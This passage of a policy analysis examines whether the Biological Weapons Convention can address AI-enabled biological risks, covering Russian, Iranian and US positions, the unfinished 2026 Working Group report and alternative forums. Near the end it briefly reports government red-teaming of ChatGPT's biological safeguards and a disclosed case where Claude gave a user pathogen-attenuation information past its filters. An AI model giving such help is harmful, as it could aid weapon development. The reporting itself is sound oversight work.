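Russia says it wants a stronger treaty. In a statement to the 2022 Review Conference, reposted by Embassy Life, it called for a "universal, legally binding, non-discriminatory protocol" covering all the treaty's articles, with effective verification. It blamed the United States for blocking such an agreement since 2001. This complaint is partly justified, since the United States did end the protocol talks.

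Russia also has a grievance about laboratories in Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said its concerns about US and Ukrainian activities had "not received a response" and that the matter remained open. But members had discussed the allegations at the 2022 consultative meeting.

Many of Russia's objections in the negotiations concern procedure. In December 2025, for example, it argued against naming the UN disarmament office as host of the aid fund, because members would have to change the host once the BWC had its own organisation. Others replied that such an organisation was at least a decade away and that members could move the fund then.

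Russia spoke more often than any other delegation that week. CBW Events could not tell whether Russia was trying to improve the text or use up the time. Earlier that year, its reports had described Iran's position as substantive but said Russia seemed to be using procedure to prevent discussion. This is one source's interpretation, but it is consistent with the repeated dispute over observers.

Russia has acted similarly outside the BWC. In November 2026 a dispute over observer rights disrupted a conference on conventional weapons where many governments wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). At the end of the week Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference agreed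 instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". That forum has no Article X to argue about, so separating science advice from aid would not necessarily have won Russia's agreement at the BWC.

#### Iran

Iran's main demand is an end to sanctions, which its Foreign Ministry called "clearly incompatible" with Article X in December 2025. The ministry said that states must remove them without delay and that a cooperation mechanism could succeed only if it had the power "to identify and address obstacles" such as sanctions. Iran had submitted its own plan for a Cooperation Committee, and in its view, a fund that only paid for training would not address the main problem. In the same statement, the ministry accused Israel of attacking peaceful biological and public health facilities in Iran in June 2025.

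Exporting countries answer that they must keep the right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. An international body that could challenge each refusal would limit that right. India and Norway, which led the talks on sanctions in August 2026, saw only "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". After rewriting a paragraph about transfer restrictions to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said, delegates did agree on all but one of its sub-paragraphs. The new wording avoided a new ruling on who was right.

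Another Iranian argument could affect AI more directly. In December 2025 Iran said that biological advances with a significant chemical aspect belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention, not the BWC. CBW Events warned that if members of the chemical treaty made the same argument in reverse, neither treaty would cover these advances. They could include a toxin designed with AI, since toxins are chemicals that living things produce.

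#### The United States

The United States had backed the Special Conference in 2024, but by August 2026 it was raising objections of its own. It opposed money from donors outside the treaty, questioned the wording on "legally-binding" verification and wanted to delete the reference to the Tianjin guidelines. It also rejected the language on regional and gender balance among the scientific experts.

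The United States has long been cautious about binding verification. CBW Events thought that US policy on donors, however, appeared to have changed, though the US delegation had not explained its concerns. Everyone else who spoke on this in plenary wanted a wider pool of donors. The Chair asked the United States and Canada to look for wording together, but they had not reported a specific result by the end of the week.

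#### Consensus or veto

Some delegations hold that multilateral agreements depend on consensus, so future bodies must also work by it. Others reply that the rule now gives each state a veto. Guthrie noted the irony that states that still resent the end of the protocol talks in 2001 are defending the consensus rule that halted them. Without that rule, other countries could have continued the talks after the United States withdrew its support.

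After the February session, CBW Events concluded that it was fair to say just a few delegations were holding up the process. That explains the sudden halts better than it explains the slow pace. Disputes over the aid fund also divided donors from recipients in many regions, and several delegations besides Russia and Iran came with fixed instructions.

### New diplomats and larger bills

The negotiators have also changed. Flávio Damico of Brazil, the group's first Chair, moved to another post in 2024, and Meyer replaced him. One of the two vice-chairs and several Friends of the Chair have changed too. Few of the delegates trained in science advice before 2022 were left by February 2026. When delegates discussed how to keep experts independent, CBW Events noticed that many of the speakers clearly had no direct experience of science advice.

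The aid talks had a similar weakness. Guthrie wrote that many amendments to the cooperation mechanism came from delegates who had clearly never worked on a development project. He suggested that governments bring people with that experience.

Even supportive governments have a reason to hesitate over the cost. CBW Events estimated in August 2025 that the first phase of new activities could double or triple the BWC's budget. Many finance ministries try to keep payments to international bodies flat, and delegates said privately that they were struggling to get increases approved. For most members, though, the amounts are tiny. A country that pays less than US$1,000 a year would owe less than US$2,000 extra if the budget tripled and its share stayed the same.

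### The final session and 2027

As of 7 December 2026, the Working Group had not adopted its report. Its tenth and last session opened that day, and Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus "this week" and to give the new mechanisms enough people and money, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The annual Meeting of States Parties was due to run from 14 to 16 December.

UNODA lists the session's venue as the Tempus Building, a temporary structure at the UN's Geneva site. In August the delegates met in the main building, where small rooms nearby made the cluster talks easier. The move makes such talks slightly harder for a group with five days left.

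If the group adopts the report in December, it will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. That conference could create both mechanisms and the working group on verification, again by consensus. Adoption would make agreement at the conference more likely, but delegations could still reopen the text. If all goes well, the scientists could probably begin to study AI in 2028.

The group might also save the report by removing whatever remains in dispute, as negotiators did in 2022. Dropping the passages on consensus and the annual meeting would leave the 2027 conference to decide who can assign the scientists an AI topic.

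If there is no agreement, the group's mandate will expire and no state will have to honour the paragraphs it accepted. Governments could still submit parts of the draft to the Review Conference as working papers. But CBW Events doubted that the conference could then achieve much, because many members would not want to pay for four more years of talks that might produce nothing. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" and returning members to where they stood in 2021.

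The annual meeting is supposed to set the dates of the Review Conference whatever happens to the report. It may manage this even if the dispute over observers continues, since earlier deadlocked meetings still scheduled the next year's work.

Some individual delegates have begun to discuss using another forum, and CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol the obvious choice. The protocol's members could deal with investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice that investigators need. The protocol has no equivalent of the convention's Article X, so they would not have to balance a science body against an aid mechanism. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it is poorly suited to dealing with AI that helps someone develop them.

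## Arguments over whether the forum is a useful channel for AI risk

Delegates who talk of moving to another forum are also judging the BWC. People who call it useful or useless on AI often mean different things, so it helps to look for five kinds of influence separately.

| Test | What would count as success | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Delegates hear about AI and raise it themselves | Many briefings and two prominent warnings, but little recorded debate |
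| Agreed text | Members adopt a decision that gives someone work to do on AI | Nothing adopted |
| Standing body | Scientists have a mandate to study AI for the members | Proposed in the draft report |
| National policy | A government changes a law, budget or office because of a BWC discussion | No example in the published accounts of the meetings |
| Company practice | An AI developer changes what it tests, releases or blocks because of the BWC | No example in those accounts either |

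A forum can attract attention to a risk for years and achieve nothing else, because attention is easier to get than agreement or changes in policy. When Guterres warned on 7 December that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported, no delegation had to agree with him. Adopting a text requires the consent of every member, and a standing body also requires money. To change national policy, a diplomat in Geneva has to persuade a ministry at home that probably has its own advisers on AI. Developers are not members, so the treaty affects them only if a government passes a law or they choose to take notice.

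Success doesn't have to come in that order, though. A government could copy a DNA-screening rule that its delegate heard about at a side event, even if the official text never mentioned AI.

Crediting the BWC with such a change would need direct evidence, such as a bill whose explanatory notes cite a BWC recommendation, or a minister's statement that a new office resulted from a session in Geneva. Timing alone is poor evidence, because everyone who follows the subject reads the same news.

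### The case for the BWC

Supporters usually first cite the convention's near-universal membership. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the total to 189 by UNODA's count, or 190 according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Someone could design a dangerous organism with a model from one country, make it in a second and release it in a third. A rule that covers nearly every country protects better against this danger than a strict rule that covers only a few.

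The treaty also already bans biological weapons designed with AI. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), an NTI competition paper, calls the treaty's definition of biological weapons "resilient and future-proof" because it depends on intent. Governments therefore do not need a new ban, which could take many years to negotiate. But the paper also identifies this reliance on intent as the treaty's critical weakness, since intent is hard to prove and members have no verification system.

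How much the ban achieves without a verification system is debatable. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* says that past violations went unpunished and left "a culture of impunity". CBW Events, however, notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the BWC a major part of the credit. The treaty's effect can't be tested directly, and armies may also have avoided these weapons because they are hard to control.

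Another argument for the forum is that China, Russia and the United States all take part, as do developing countries, which had no vote on the AI laws that the European Union and California have passed. The meetings also provide a place for unofficial contacts. The American, Chinese and other specialists in the INHR/CNAS working group used the BWC as one of their meeting places in 2025.

Supporters add that the treaty has people in each country who already deal with biological weapons. Since 2006 its Review Conferences have encouraged members to name a national contact point. Such an official may know the laboratory regulators, the export-licensing office and the health ministry, and could raise AI risks with all of them.

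These BWC contacts may not know much about AI. INHR/CNAS recommended that each government create or designate an institution as its official technical contact on AI and biology, both for its own agencies and for other governments. The organisations that endorsed this evidently did not think the existing contacts were enough. A country could still give the job to its BWC contact and train that person, which would be quicker than starting from nothing.

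The discussions held alongside the August 2026 session offer a more practical argument for the forum. UNIDIR describes a World Health Organization tool that takes officials through their country's controls on risky biology, gives them a risk score and identifies what to do first. Another group, IBBIS, has built open-source software for screening DNA orders and a map of more than fifty regulatory frameworks. Governments can use these resources without permission from Russia or anyone else. If the BWC is to affect national policy soon, it seems more likely to do so through governments adopting such tools than through the negotiated report.

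### Looking for a government that acted

The accounts published by CBW Events, UNIDIR and INHR/CNAS do not describe any government changing its AI policy because of a BWC discussion. The BWC's influence on national AI policy is unproven, but it could have gone unrecorded, because these accounts cover meetings and proposals, and ministries rarely say where they found an idea they borrowed.

Trump announced the US proposal for an AI verification system in New York, and American diplomats then used the General Assembly's First Committee to encourage other countries to join it, according to SIPRI. Any influence was limited and went from Washington to Geneva, so the proposal doesn't show that the forum shaped US policy.

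In a second, more recent possible case, the White House reportedly told senior officials in several agencies to examine how to counter biological threats that advanced AI makes possible, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*. The order was reported in August 2026, the month in which *Science* published the study of AI-designed viruses and the Working Group held its ninth session. Officials could have been responding to the study, to warnings from AI companies, to their own intelligence or to colleagues who work on the BWC. The German Marshall Fund does not connect the order with the Working Group's session, and the other explanations seem more likely.

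### The case against

Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, argues that the BWC's negotiators had state laboratories and battlefield weapons in mind. Today the threat may be a sequence of steps spread over several countries: a design on a computer, an order for DNA, some experiments at a contract laboratory and a rented production line. The treaty prohibits the finished product but does not address much of the work that leads to it.

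Digital transfers make exports harder to control. A company can send a genetic sequence or a laboratory protocol abroad in seconds, and a customer can run experiments remotely in a "cloud laboratory". Exporting countries coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, which keeps common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. But participation is voluntary, and many BWC members have not joined.

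Controls on individuals are another weak point. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that stop private groups and individuals from acquiring biological weapons. Giordano notes that countries have carried out the resolution unevenly. The BWC's own Article IV has a similar problem, since no BWC body checks whether members have passed adequate laws.

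Critics also object that the BWC has no authority over AI companies. The same is true of most treaties, but a treaty can commit governments to regulate companies, so the objection is weaker than critics sometimes suggest. A stronger objection is that members have not agreed on what to require of AI developers, and would have no regular way to check whether any government had imposed those requirements.

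The forum's speed is harder to defend, because Review Conferences are held every five years and decisions require consensus. The planned science body would provide advice sooner, but governments would still have to act on it.

Giordano wants to keep the treaty, and some of his remedies would suit it better than others. One is a "living" annex on biotechnology, with shared definitions and indicators of suspicious activity, which members would update "bi-annually". They would probably struggle to agree on the first version, because many of them dislike naming technologies. They could also disagree about the timetable. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 delegates had to consult documents in six languages to settle whether an earlier conference had used "biannually" to mean twice a year or every two years.

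His proposal for benchmarks looks more workable. BWC members would build on Resolution 1540 by describing what national laws on laboratory licensing, biosecurity and enforcement should contain, and would help poorer countries meet that standard. This would deal directly with individuals and give developing countries some of the help they want under Article X. Members could add AI models to the benchmarks later.

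Giordano also proposes a forum for companies, universities, research funders and journals, linked to the BWC but not bound by its procedures, so no single government could stop it from discussing AI. Its standards would not be binding, so they would matter only where companies adopted them or national regulators wrote them into law.

### James Lewis's critique

After the news about AI-designed viruses in August 2026, several people called for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. James Lewis rejected the idea in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank. He argued that such an agreement would need three things.

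Lewis argues that an agreement on AI would first require governments to see the same danger. American and Russian leaders had lived through the Second World War and then the Cuban Missile Crisis, and their shared fear made nuclear agreements possible. Governments would also have to agree that the danger called for action. Lewis finds Russia's thinking on AI unclear and believes that China, though worried about AI weapons, thinks it can manage the risk without slowing development. Finally, there would have to be few participants, since each new one makes agreement harder. He therefore considers the United Nations the wrong place to start, and he would not let companies or campaigners take part as equals.

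He also suspects that China might welcome talks on AI as a way to slow the United States. In earlier negotiations on conventional arms, he writes, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but left out its own.

Biology adds its own difficulties. Brewing equipment can also grow dangerous organisms, so negotiators once considered restricting breweries. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 on the basis of satellite images and soil samples. He says the suspicion concerned biological weapons, but American officials had accused the plant of helping to make a chemical nerve agent. His mistake does not undermine his point that remote evidence can mislead a government into a serious error.

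Lewis also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side, and that AI does not change this. He overstates his case when he writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japanese forces spread plague in China during the Second World War, and anthrax sent through the post killed five people in the United States in 2001. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the danger of infecting one's own side would not deter every attacker. It would also be less of a deterrent to a small group whose members were willing to die.

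He mainly objects to a new agreement on AI. He would rather ask what governments need to add to existing agreements, and he gives the BWC as an example. His article is therefore a stronger argument against a separate AI treaty negotiated at the United Nations than against the effort to take up AI in Geneva.

Parts of the argument can be answered fairly well. Pacific Forum suggests that openly available biological AI models could lead rivals to cooperate, because the models belong to no state and threaten every state. Some Chinese and American organisations have already endorsed the same recommendations. However, these are experts and institutes, and on agreements they recommended only that governments hold talks to explore them.

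The BWC's record also gives mixed support to Lewis's point about numbers. Most members were not the obstacle. A smaller negotiation would still need the United States and China, and Lewis expects that Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join. It would then include two of the governments that objected in August 2026. Leaving out most developing countries would save time by removing the bargain over aid and sanctions. But the countries left out would have no obligations, and anyone there could still download an open model.

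AI could be added to the BWC by formal amendment. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of members accept it, so no single state can block it at that stage. However, it binds only the states that accept it, and the countries with the most important AI laboratories could stay out.

His doubts about political will are the hardest to answer. Supporters of the BWC can show that Chinese and Russian diplomats attend, negotiate and sometimes compromise, but they cannot point to any proposal on AI safeguards that either government has made there.

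### What happened elsewhere in 2025 and 2026

Other channels produced more concrete measures in the same two years. California's SB-53 and parts of the EU AI Act now require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage serious risks, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering*. The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by experts from many countries, which found that most risk management at these companies was still voluntary.

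| Channel | Dated action | Whom it affects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Governor signed SB-53 in September 2025 | Developers of the largest models | Smaller biological design tools |
| European Union | Duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Tools built only for biology |
| White House | Order to agencies on AI-enabled biological threats, reported in August 2026 | US government agencies | Directs officials to study the problem |
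| AI summits | Company safety frameworks fell due at the Paris summit in February 2025 | Companies that had made the promise | No penalty for a weak framework |
| Developers | Stronger biological safeguards from May 2025; users blocked by September 2026 | Each company's own users | Other companies' models and open ones |
| BWC | Draft report still unadopted on 7 December 2026 | 189 governments, if adopted | No direct authority over companies or individuals |

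At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Several did so by the deadline, but a company can abandon a promise made at a summit more easily than a legal duty.

Government testing institutes have influenced products more directly. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to get past the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that the company had fixed weaknesses the testers reported. OpenAI took part voluntarily, but public officials still got it to change its safeguards within months. Nobody has yet documented that kind of result for the BWC.

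Developers made the quickest changes. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training to make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent in July. In September 2026 Anthropic described the users it had blocked, and Google reported a single case of someone trying to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*.

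These safeguards also sometimes fail. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, Claude gave a user information because the research was about attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen, as vaccine makers often do. The company's filters did not block the exchange. Outsiders would not have known about it if Anthropic had not published it.

The new Californian and European laws may not cover developers of biological design tools. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than were used for the models behind the new bacteriophages. The European duties apply to general-purpose models, and a tool trained only on genomes is not one. The BWC bans a weapon whatever the size of the model that helped design it, but members would have to pass their own laws before the ban affected the developer.

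Most of these actions have a documented origin outside Geneva. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB-53 followed their report. Anthropic and OpenAI acted under their own safety policies.

The BWC could still have had some indirect influence on AI companies. They treat help with biological weapons as one of the first things a model must refuse, and they rarely need to explain why. A treaty that has banned such weapons for half a century probably helped create that assumption. Nobody can measure how much, and the assumption could also come from the Geneva Protocol, national criminal law or a general horror of disease.

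### What it might cost to use the BWC

Time spent on AI in Geneva could duplicate work that others do better. Smith and colleagues describe the BWC as the source of the core obligations in a wider system, where other instruments support functions such as export controls and laboratory oversight. Export-control officials, for example, are better placed to decide whether a model or dataset needs a licence. Experts already review the general evidence on AI risks in the International AI Safety Report, and the chemical weapons body has finished its own study of AI.

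A BWC science body could avoid most of this by keeping to questions its members have a special reason to ask. It could advise on whether a new design method makes it harder to recognise a breach of Article I, or which research in AI and biology poorer countries would most like to share. The German Marshall Fund sees fragmentation as the larger problem and would bring technical experts into diplomatic and security work more systematically, so that existing institutions could share knowledge without the need for a new one.

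Alarm about AI could also do harm. In the NTI article, written for the day of the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, Nathan Paxton argues that perceptions may contribute more to the danger than the technology does. American politicians and company leaders say that AI could become immensely powerful and that China must not catch up. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States wants an advantage in biological weapons too, and respond with work that looks threatening to Washington. Each side could then believe it was only defending itself.

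Discussion at the BWC could make such fears worse, especially if delegates used the topic of AI to revive old accusations about each other's laboratories. It could also ease those fears, because members can ask one another for explanations. However, a government that doubts the answer has little way to check it.

The last worry is about priorities. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, regarded AI-enabled biological weapons as a distant possibility and saw more immediate value in using AI to assess biological threats. That view may understate the risk from AI, but ordinary pathogens are no less dangerous than before. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that the treaty's measures must also cover threats to agriculture and to military equipment and supplies.

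A one-person delegation that spends an hour on AI cannot spend it on anything else. In August 2025, delegates ran out of things to say about science half a day early, so a discussion of AI would have displaced nothing. By August 2026 they were short of time, and the same discussion might have displaced work on the science body that would later study AI.

### Moving work to the Geneva Protocol

If the final session fails, some delegates may argue more openly for the 1925 Geneva Protocol. CBW Events describes the talk so far as "murmurings" from individuals, and no delegation has formally proposed the idea. The protocol is attractive because disputes over aid would not hold up scientific advice there.

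Investigations would be the most suitable subject. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, which SIPRI lists among the measures that support the ban. Its investigators might one day have to determine whether an unfamiliar virus came from nature, an ordinary laboratory or AI-assisted design. Scientists could start preparing methods for that now.

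A ban on use in war offers no basis for discussing most other items on the AI agenda, such as access to models or the screening of DNA orders, and it does not cover attacks by a lone individual in peacetime. The protocol also has no secretariat, budget or regular meetings. But there is a precedent for convening a conference, because France, which keeps the original treaty, hosted one for the protocol's parties and other states in Paris in 1989.

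Moving to the protocol would not exclude the states that have objected at the BWC. Russia, Iran and the United States are all parties to it, and any of them could block a decision there if they insisted on consensus. Developing countries might also resent losing the link to Article X, though some other states like the protocol because it lacks that link. A small group of willing governments could support scientific work for the Secretary-General's investigators without a new conference and leave the rest of the AI agenda at the BWC.
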